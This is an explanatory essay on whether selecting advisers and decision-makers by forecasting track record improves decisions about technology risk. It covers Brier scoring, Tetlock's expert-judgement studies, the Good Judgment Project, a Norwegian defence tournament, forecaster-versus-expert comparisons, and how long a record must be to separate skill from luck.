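# Selecting decision-makers by track record: does it improve collective decisions on technology risk?

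## Choosing advisers and decision-makers by past accuracy

A regulator deciding whether to license a gene-edited microbe, a reactor design or a powerful AI system has to ask somebody how likely serious harm is, and it usually chooses that person by qualifications, rank or political process. Under record-based selection, an institution instead collects people's past judgements and scores them against what happened. It then uses these track records to decide whom to consult, how much weight to give their advice, or whom to put in charge.

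Would choosing decision-makers by past accuracy improve collective decisions about technology risk? Technology risk here means the chance of serious harm from a technology, including harm that is rare or unprecedented. Rare and unprecedented harms cause much of the difficulty, because a track record requires outcomes, and the worst technological harms have so far happened rarely or never.

### Three uses of a record

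The most modest use of track records is to choose whom to consult. An agency might put a year's worth of questions to two hundred applicants and invite the twenty with the best scores onto its advisory panel. It could instead keep everyone and give more weight in the panel's joint estimate to people with better scores. Cooke's method sets such weights for expert panels from the experts' answers to test questions. The agency could also let people whose earlier judgements turned out well make the decisions themselves.

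A track record has to show far more to justify an appointment than it does for the other two uses. An adviser with a good score supplies a probability, and somebody else decides what to do about it. An appointed official also decides how much risk to accept and who should bear it, and no forecasting score measures whether a person does that well.

Institutions now choose advisers and decision-makers mostly by credentials, seniority, representation or election. Credentials show that established people in a field consider someone competent, and seniority shows long service. A track record is an alternative to these two, since all three are used as evidence that a person will be right. It is a poor substitute for representation or election, which serve other purposes: representation gives a seat to people affected by a decision, and election lets voters remove whoever decides badly.

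*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) distinguishes experts, who can be identified from a résumé, from skilled forecasters, who have done well where others rigorously tracked their accuracy. How far the two groups overlap is an empirical question. Track records can be useful even if forecasters are not better than experts overall. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) points out that forecasters with public scores are easier to rank. A policymaker who cannot tell good experts from mediocre ones may therefore be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert, even if the best expert would outperform both.

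The adviser could also be an AI system. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialised AI forecasters now score about as well as superforecasters, the top performers from Tetlock's later tournaments, although the two groups answered different questions.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a stated probability and a question that will eventually have a clear answer, such as whether any laboratory will report an accidental infection with a given virus before 2030. The statement that a technology "could be dangerous" can't be scored because it provides neither.

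The best-known formula comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a fair way to grade rain forecasts. In its simple form, the Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.49. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. A person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

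Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. If someone puts 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no", and the answer is "yes", each gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Some tournaments use this doubled form, which runs from 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which scale they are on.

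Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather. He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way", and what he found was an example of a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is b and reports r. Her expected score is

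b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

Her report has no effect on the first term on the right. The second term is smallest, at zero, when r equals b, so any departure from her real belief makes her expected score worse. Not every reasonable-looking formula has this property. Take the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, and a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely:

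| She reports | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, she gets her best expected Brier score by reporting 70%, but if she is scored on the plain gap between forecast and outcome, she does best by reporting 100%.

A Brier score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone distinguish the wet occasions from the dry ones, and they would have scored 0.42 on the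 doubled scale. The forecasts in Brier's example scored a better 0.19. Similarly, a safety adviser who gives every chemical plant the industry's average accident rate may be well calibrated without knowing which plant to inspect.

When an institution compares people by raw score, someone who answered only easy questions will look very accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a common correction: for each question, subtract the average score of the others who answered it from the person's score and divide by the spread of those scores, then average the results across questions. The Brier score also penalizes a false alarm and a missed warning equally when the errors are the same size. A regulator that considers one worse than the other will have to account for the difference when it decides how to act on the forecast.

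### Tetlock's study of expert judgement

Many experts take part in public debate, but "it is odd to keep score", as the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2005) wrote in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the present interest in track records comes from that book. Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s and continued for about two decades. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. Other sources usually give a figure of about 28,000 predictions. Most questions had three possible answers, each with its own probability, which would explain the difference.

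Participants in Tetlock's study forecast by spreading ten points over three possible outcomes, on subjects inside and outside their own fields. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock then compared the participants' forecasts with those of a "chimp" that gave each outcome 33%, Berkeley undergraduates, well-informed people from outside the field, rules that predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models.

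According to a later summary in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011), the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation, and the statistical models beat everyone. Tetlock has described the main finding as overconfidence. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when political experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

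Style of thinking separated better forecasters from worse, while qualifications, years of experience and access to classified information did not. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling forecasters who fit events into a single big idea hedgehogs and those who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them foxes. Foxes scored higher on both calibration and discrimination. They also learned more from surprises, and by Collins's account shifted their views about 59% as far as probability theory required, against 19% for hedgehogs. Hedgehogs often defended their errors as the right mistake to make, since it is better to be safe than sorry. People who warn about technology might want to use the same defence. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for it, and foxes still scored higher.

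Popular accounts of these findings are harsher on experts. The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who took Tetlock's book to show that professional students of world affairs are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". The British politician Michael Gove cited the findings during the Brexit debate as grounds for doubting the experts. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that this was "a somewhat dangerous misreading". The popular accounts omit that the undergraduates' forecasts were far worse than the experts'.

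Even the milder finding may be unfair to experts. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock left out questions that specialists would consider dumb, and so left out the ones on which they agree and are mostly right. Caplan later wrote, also at Econlib (2007), that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". This is a good objection to the comparison with chance, but a weaker one to the comparison with extrapolation rules, which did better than the experts on the same questions. Quirk (2010), in *The trouble with experts*, argues that experts have useful advice in many policy areas, and that politicians seize on their extreme views and overlook what they agree about. Buturovic (2010), in *Putting political experts to the test*, notes that Tetlock did not test forecasts of policies' effects, which are often what a government most wants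 to know.

The study is only suggestive about selecting people by record. Nearly everyone in Tetlock's pool was already a professional, typically with a doctorate and twelve years in the field, so the data show that additional credentials added little among people who had plenty, not that knowledge is worthless. The undergraduates' results suggest that knowledge does help. Gardner and Tetlock put the point of diminishing returns at about the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers. Tetlock also did not check whether the best scorers stayed best, which an institution choosing by record would need to know. His book did lead others to investigate that question. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman read the book as proof that accurate long-term political forecasting is nearly impossible, and credited it with moving the US intelligence community to spend heavily on improving accuracy, in his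 introduction to Tetlock's later *How to Win at Forecasting*. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project grew out of that spending.

### Goldman's case for the track record

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can rationally choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side offers, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), signs of vested interest or bias, and track records. He thought track records might be the layperson's "best source of evidence".

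The other four all run into trouble. A layperson usually cannot check the premises of a technical argument, and a polished debater may sound better informed than she is. Counting heads works only if the heads are partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim and Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

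If one expert would agree with another whether or not the other was right, that agreement adds no evidence, even if a hundred experts do the same. Credentials have a related weakness, because they rest on agreement with whoever awarded them. Bias is easier to see. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But checking for bias doesn't help in choosing between two experts when both have something to gain, or when their whole field shares the same bias.

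Goldman argues that a layperson who knows too little to judge an expert's present claim may still be able to judge her past ones, because a claim he can't check at one time may become checkable later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. If someone repeatedly gets such things right in advance, a layperson can infer that she has information or a method that others lack, even if he doesn't understand the method.

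Goldman does not claim that checking track records will often help, since a juror, for example, cannot collect the records of rival witnesses. Still, a few verified experts can support trust in many others, because they train students and can vouch for colleagues. On this view, credentials are worth most when the chain of training and certification leads back to someone whose success outsiders could check.

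Goldman's argument is weaker for technology risk than for eclipses, for two reasons. First, it depends on people eventually seeing the right answer, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out who foresaw it. Second, Goldman plays down luck by pointing to problems with innumerable possible answers, such as how to land a craft on the moon. Most forecasting questions have only two or three possible answers, so people often guess them right.

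### Five conditions

Choosing forecasters by track record can improve a ministry's decisions about technology only if their past accuracy reflects skill rather than luck and the ministry takes their forecasts into account.

1. The record has to show skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise a tournament organiser with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask 100 or more questions and keep the top 2%. Few agencies could do that, and with a shorter record luck plays a larger part in who comes out on top.

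2. The people chosen have to improve the group's judgement, which does not follow from their being better one by one. In Tetlock's data the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' wilder errors cancelled out. An institution that had dropped them for their poor individual scores might have gained very little.

3. Their skill has to carry over to technology risk. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that accurate forecasters tend to do well at other quantitative and logical tasks, which is encouraging. On the other side, Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, argue that true expertise develops only where there are reliable and learnable links between cues and outcomes. Elections and inflation figures come round again and again. Unprecedented accidents by definition do not.

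4. Decisions have to respond to the advice. Gardner and Tetlock tell how the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young wartime statistician, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and said so. The reply was that the commanding general knew they were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". Accurate forecasts may also leave out what officials want most. The Institute for Progress quotes a forecaster's account of Britain's pandemic response, in which Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, found explanations of how the disease spread among the most useful things he received, ahead of forecasts.

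5. Being judged by record must not spoil people's behaviour. A proper scoring rule makes candour the best policy for someone who wants a good average score. Someone who wants to finish first, or get noticed, may do better with a bold forecast that will probably fail. Tschoegl and Armstrong cite research by Roy Batchelor which found that private-sector forecasters have incentives to lean towards optimism or pessimism so as to stand out from the crowd. An official whose promotion depends on results has a further option that a weather forecaster lacks, which is to steer clear of the difficult cases.

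## How forecasting tournaments find skilled forecasters

The largest test of whether a forecasting record shows skill began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted better ways to collect probability estimates from many people and combine them. It paid five research teams to compete at this for four years in a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, put the total at more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

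IARPA insisted on numbers because analysts usually write that an event is "likely" or "possible", and readers disagree about what such words mean. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the phrase thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took it as something better.

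### The ACE tournament

All the teams worked on the same questions, about 500 over the four years, on subjects such as changes of leader, international negotiations, pandemics and economic shifts. One question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. About three quarters of the questions had two possible answers, and the rest had up to five. Questions stayed open for 112 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities on any of those days.

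IARPA used the doubled form of the Brier score. Someone who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of staying in power in Syria and a 40% chance of being ousted would score 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if he stayed and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 if he fell. (Mellers and colleagues, who were on the winning team, give 0.16 and 0.36 for this example, but those are the scores on the simple scale.) IARPA then averaged the scores over days, people and questions, and the team with the lowest average won.

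The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led from the University of Pennsylvania, won IARPA's forecasting tournament every year. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, report that the project beat the four rival teams by 35% to 72%.

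Some of that lead had little to do with forecasting methods. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* notes that Tetlock has acknowledged that the other teams were worse managed and that his academic reputation probably attracted better volunteers. The win is therefore weak evidence for choosing people by track record. The project's experiments on its own volunteers are more informative.

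### Inside the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers online. It paid them up to $250 a season regardless of their accuracy, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The researchers gave them tests of abstract reasoning, numeracy and political knowledge, and a questionnaire on whether they looked for evidence against their own beliefs. People who scored higher on these tended to forecast better.

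In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), Mellers and her colleagues found that accuracy was also correlated with two habits, deliberating for longer and updating forecasts more often. Frequency of updating was the strongest behavioural predictor. Abilities, attitudes, habits, training and teamwork together had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

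The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions. Some took a training module of about an hour that taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, average the estimates they found, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams that shared information and debated their reasons. Training and teamwork both improved Brier scores, and teams outperformed individuals in all four years.

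The trained forecasters also recorded which parts of the training they used for each prediction. AI Impacts reports that predictions made by looking at comparable past cases averaged a score of 0.17, while those made with the next best technique averaged 0.26. Part of that difference may arise because questions with plenty of comparable past cases are probably easier.

At the end of each year, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them into elite teams for the next year, while everyone else continued as before.

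The last step was to combine thousands of individual forecasts into one. The project's most successful formula converted each probability into odds, took the geometric mean of the odds, and raised the result to a power the researchers had estimated from earlier data. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and the geometric mean is 2.41, which corresponds to 71%. If the power is 2, the odds become 5.8 and the combined forecast is 85%.

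This last adjustment is called extremizing, because it moves the group's forecast towards 0 or 100%. The usual justification is that each person holds only some of the evidence, so if three people lean the same way for different reasons, the group has grounds to be more confident than its average member. The formula also discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort.

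Mellers and colleagues report that this method beat the plain average of a control group by as much as 60%, and that its forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. It is less clear how much extremizing contributed. One expert told AI Impacts that more recent data made its success in the tournament look like a fluke. In the second year a single superforecaster, Doug Lorch, did better than the algorithm, with a score of 0.14. The algorithm helped most when the forecasters were ordinary. Tetlock has estimated that the combined forecast of some 300 typical volunteers can be nearly as accurate as that of ten superforecasters, so an institution with a big enough crowd may gain less from selection than one would expect from individual scores.

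### Did the best stay the best?

Any contest has a top 2%, even if its results are due to luck. To show that the superforecasters were skilled, the project had to show that they kept doing well on questions that had not been used to select them.

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions. For two years in a row, they did not fall back towards the average, as they would have if their earlier success had been luck. Two figures usually accompany this claim. Across all the project's forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was about 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. AI Impacts traces both figures to a single page of *Superforecasting*, the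 popular book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner.

The 70% figure is a little less impressive than the journal article's wording suggests. Three in ten superforecasters lost the title within a year, which AI Impacts describes as some regression to the mean. Still, a correlation of 0.65 is high for online volunteers, many of whom must have lost interest or become busy during that time. It is also close to the 0.64 that the researchers got from all their tests, conditions and habits combined. The two numbers measure different things, but an agency that already has a year of someone's scores probably has little need for an intelligence test.

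The data contain other evidence of skill. People who were accurate about one region, question format or time horizon tended to be accurate about others. Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made their scores significantly worse, so when a superforecaster said 63% rather than 60%, the extra precision tended to improve accuracy. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

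After the tournament, many of the superforecasters went to work for Good Judgment. The company's *Superforecasters* (2021) compares their accuracy over the next six years with that of a large group of other online forecasters. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* cites it for the claim that superforecasters score 30% to 40% better than forecasters in general. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the comparison extends the record well beyond the original four years.

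### The help that came with the title

These results are imperfect evidence for selection because the project did more than select people. Once people became superforecasters, they also had able teammates, a flattering title and another year of practice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask one another questions. Mellers, Stone and colleagues concluded that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created".

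A rough calculation suggests that the help may have mattered. If scores in each year follow a bell curve and the correlation between years is 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would be in the top 2% again the next year. The project's figure was 70%. Better working conditions could explain much of the difference, but so could a more lenient rule for keeping the title, or top performers who are steadier than a bell curve implies.

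The project wanted to win, so it put its top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams. Randomly assigning only some of them to elite teams would have settled the matter more cleanly.

#### Training and teams, rescored

Schuler, Murmann and two other researchers later returned to the project's public data, which contain 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. In *Individual foresight* (2025), they object to the scoring method used in most earlier research. That method averages a person's errors from the day of their first forecast, so anyone who waits until the answer is nearly obvious gets an excellent score.

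Their preferred alternative covers every day the question was open and gives later days more weight:

time-weighted score = Σ (t × Brier score on day t) / Σ t

Here t is the day number. A day without a forecast counts as if the person had spread their probability evenly over the possible answers. For example, a question might have two possible answers and stay open for ten days. Anna assigns a 70% probability to the right answer from the first day. Ben makes no forecast until the tenth day, when he assigns it 95%.

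| | Usual score | Time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, 70% from day 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ben, 95% on day 10 only | 0.005 | 0.41 |

Ben's time-weighted score is only slightly better than the 0.5 that someone who never answered would get, although he looks brilliant on the usual score.

Schuler and colleagues argue for counting late errors more heavily than early ones. Forecasting gets easier as evidence comes in, they say, so a late error is less excusable, and a person who was right early and wrong late was probably lucky. A regulator looking for early warnings might well want to count early errors more heavily instead.

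Training and teamwork were still associated with slightly better accuracy under the usual score, but not under the time-weighted score. The association also disappeared under an older score that weights every day equally and fills in missing days with the group's average forecast, so the result does not depend on accepting the new weights. Most personality traits and thinking styles mattered very little under any of the scores.

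Membership of an elite team was the exception, with by far the strongest association with accuracy of the 29 variables the researchers examined. As they point out, the project did not assign people to those teams at random, so the result can't show how much of the association comes from the people and how much from the teams. But if ordinary teamwork and training do so little, they are less likely to explain most of the superforecasters' advantage, although elite teams may work differently from ordinary ones.

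#### The Norwegian tournament

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) came closer to testing selection by itself. From 2017 to 2020 it ran a tournament in which 1,375 people made 465,673 predictions on 240 questions about Norwegian security (FFI, 2022). The questions included whether Russian military aircraft would violate Norway's airspace within a year and what share of GDP the country would spend on defence. Anyone could take part, and the forecasters ranged from researchers and military officers to amateurs.

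FFI made the task harder than IARPA had. Its forecasters worked alone, without training, and had one week to answer each question, after which they could not revise their answers. The average question had a horizon of 521 days, compared with roughly 100 in IARPA's tournament. FFI chose these conditions because defence planners have to commit early and can't keep adjusting a forecast until the event.

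Norwegian participants as a whole were less accurate than the Good Judgment Project's, which FFI attributes mainly to these differences in design. But FFI's top group was about as accurate as the American superforecasters were in their first forecasts, before any updating. The groups scored −0.36 and −0.37 respectively on a standardised scale where lower is better. FFI suggests that there may be an upper limit to how well anyone can predict politics, and that an institution can reach it just by finding the right people.

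The match is less impressive than it looks. According to the discussion below *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, FFI picked its 60 superforecasters by their scores on the same 150 questions it then used to evaluate them. Some of those 60 must have been lucky, and the −0.36 includes their luck. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by their scores on one year's questions and evaluated them on the next year's, which is a stricter test.

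In a stricter check of its own, FFI found that the 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed ahead over the remaining 125. This is the best evidence here that a record alone can identify skilled people, because nobody trained these forecasters or put them in teams between the two sets of questions.

The Norwegian results also complicate Tetlock's account of foxes and hedgehogs. Numeracy, knowledge and open-minded thinking correlated with accuracy, as they had in America, but scores on a fox-and-hedgehog questionnaire did not. People who said they had approached the questions in a foxlike way were more accurate. A personality test would therefore be a poor way for an agency to find foxes.

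The tournament also took less than half a year of one researcher's work, most of it spent writing questions. A ministry could spare that much staff time, even if it couldn't recruit on the scale of ACE.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters, that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. He reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepts and other secret data, and cited only a participant in the project.

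People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA's programme manager Seth Goldstein and others. It compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal exchange for US analysts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of how likely the event is. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23. Lower scores are better, so the project was 34.7% more accurate.

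Ignatius can't have got his number from this. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen the previous year's results, but they don't know whether he did.

The comparison has bigger problems than its date. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a search for every study comparing forecasters with experts, found that people had widely misread this one. (Arb is a research consultancy run by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin.) The project's winning entry pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, rather than from superforecasters alone. It weighted forecasters by past accuracy, expertise and psychological tests, then extremized the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). Goldstein's team also chose this entry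 afterwards as the most accurate of about twenty methods, although several others came within 2% of it.

The analysts had no such help. Their forecast was the price in a prediction market that apparently had little trading. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Leech and Yagudin later wrote for the Institute for Progress that, in a fair comparison, the amateurs had an advantage of about 10%, which is not statistically significant.

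Good Judgment has accepted much of this. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. As an indirect comparison, they note that in the tournament's fourth year, the superforecasters' own prediction market did about as well as the weighted method that had beaten the analysts the year before. This is suggestive, but the fourth-year comparison did not include the analysts' market, and the analysts' scores might have changed too.

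The market may also not represent expert opinion well, as Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting for the intelligence agencies, argued in a comment on the Arb review. Analysts tend to be specialists, but they chose which questions to trade on, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble for fun.

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner had five analysts read 41 intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities implied by the forecasts in them. The US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than these estimates. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019), Mandel disputed the conclusion that the market was more accurate than the reports. Readers who were better forecasters themselves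 extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, so the study may have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

Mandel and Barnes (2017) studied intelligence reports more directly in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, and their results were more favorable to the analysts. They collected 3,622 forecasts and converted the 2,013 that used words like "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were very well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that did not. If anything, the analysts were underconfident, whereas Tetlock had found his political experts overconfident.

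Inside information has also plainly helped in some cases. The Institute for Progress notes that from early December 2021, US intelligence was warning of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle of Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

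The evidence supports only a narrower version of the famous claim, that a well-designed method for combining amateur forecasts beat a poorly designed method for combining professional ones. This gives an agency very little help in choosing between outsiders with good records and its own specialists. The agency might do better to start by improving how it collects its specialists' forecasts.

### Diseases, and experts who forecast

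The comparisons on infectious disease are closer to technology risk, and at least one is fairer. The forecasting company Hypermind used 217 questions about disease to compare health experts, experienced forecasters, and people who were both. The experienced forecasters did about 3% better than the average of the experts. According to technicalities and colleagues, this unpublished study was the only one they could find that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts.

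A health ministry could reasonably ignore an advantage as small as 3%. The Institute for Progress suggests that the true gap may be larger, because these experts had all chosen to take up forecasting and were probably better at it than their colleagues. It guesses that the best forecasters are at least 10% better than experts with no training in probability. It based this guess on a handful of uneven studies, and no single experiment has produced the figure.

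When both groups forecast US COVID-19 cases and deaths by certain dates, Metaculus users were collectively more accurate than a panel of experts, which is some further evidence of the forecasters' skill. An anonymous user of the site also gave one of the earliest warnings about the virus, when many public health experts and journalists were playing down the danger. That warning is poor evidence of skill, because a site with thousands of users will usually have someone who turns out to be right.

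The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Getting It Righter* reports that Good Judgment also estimated cases and deaths, looking a year ahead when most other forecasters were looking only weeks ahead. Policymakers could use forecasts at that range, since a government can order vaccines or build hospital capacity in a year. The longer range does not by itself make these forecasts more accurate, and the comparison with the experts on Metaculus does not cover them.

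The most useful result in the Hypermind study may be that experts with forecasting experience did better than both the other experts and the generalists. This makes sense, as they knew the diseases and how to turn that knowledge into a probability. But it doesn't show that forecasting practice made them better, because experts who take up forecasting may have been more careful to begin with.

Becoming that sort of expert may not be very hard. The Arb review suggests, with only 33% confidence, that subject knowledge, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters. It also suggests, with 40% confidence, that subject knowledge could matter a great deal in complicated fields such as machine learning, in which case it might be better to look for competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting than to teach the field to generalists.

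Researchers have since brought the two groups together on questions about technology itself, including in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants. But an agency can act on the disease results without deciding which group is better, by scoring the specialists it already consults and listening more to the ones who do well. Ruhl thinks much of the promise of forecasting platforms is that they could identify good experts more reliably than the usual signals, such as a PhD.

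## How long a record must be to separate skill from luck

An agency that scores its own specialists has to decide how many questions to ask them before acting on the results. If it asks too few, it will mostly reward luck. Exam designers have the same problem, and forecasting researchers have borrowed their methods.

### Reliability and shrinkage

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, start from a simple model in the theory of testing:

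observed score = skill + error

Skill is the score a person would average over an endless supply of similar questions. Error is everything else, and in forecasting most of it is luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from skill:

reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of error)

Reliability runs from 0, when the scores are all luck, to 1, when they are all skill. Nobody can observe skill directly, but if the same people answer two similar sets of questions, the correlation between their two scores estimates the reliability of each set.

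Longer records are more reliable because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Averaging a person's scores over n questions leaves the variance of skill unchanged and divides the variance of error by n, as long as the errors on different questions are independent. If a single question has reliability r, the reliability of n questions is therefore

r_n = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Suppose r is 0.02, so 98% of the variation in scores on any one question is luck. For someone who scored 2 standard deviations above average on one set of questions, the last column of the table gives their expected score on another set of the same length.

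| Questions | Reliability | Expected next score (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 1.8 |

The value of 0.02 is illustrative but plausible. It implies a correlation of 0.67 between two sets of 100 questions, which is close to the Good Judgment Project's year-to-year correlation of about 0.65.

The expected next score is the first score multiplied by the reliability, an adjustment called shrinkage. People with outstanding scores have usually been both skilled and lucky, and they can't count on being lucky again. Shrinkage matters most when candidates have records of different lengths. At a reliability of 0.02 per question, someone 1.5 standard deviations above average after 100 questions is a slightly better choice than someone 2 standard deviations above average after 25.

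The formula can overstate a record's reliability in two ways. First, it can count related questions as if they were independent. Forecasts about the same war tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them provide less evidence of skill than ten forecasts on unrelated subjects. An agency that asks a hundred questions about one technology has the same problem. Second, the formula can be applied to a panel whose members are all about equally skilled. Most of the difference between their scores will then be due to luck, even on questions that would easily separate good forecasters from bad ones in the general public. Reliability figures from open tournaments may therefore be too high for a panel of professors.

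### Why one forecast shows so little

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows how luck enters a forecaster's score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50% and a forecaster says 60%. Her expected Brier score is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for someone who knew the true probability, so her mistake worsens her expected score by 0.01. But her actual score will be 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so luck moves it by 0.1 in either direction, ten times as much as the mistake does.

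The effect of luck on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions it is about 0.01, the same size as the penalty for being ten percentage points off. A forecaster who is always ten points off has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

Real agencies have to compare two imperfect people, without knowing any true probabilities. For this MacKay derives an upper limit on the luck. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, then the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores is at most

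δ / √n

If two forecasters' estimates typically differ by ten percentage points (δ = 0.1), the standard deviation of the gap between their scores over 100 questions is at most 0.01. A gap of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, is good evidence that one forecaster is really better. The agency would need 400 questions to have the same confidence in a gap of 0.01.

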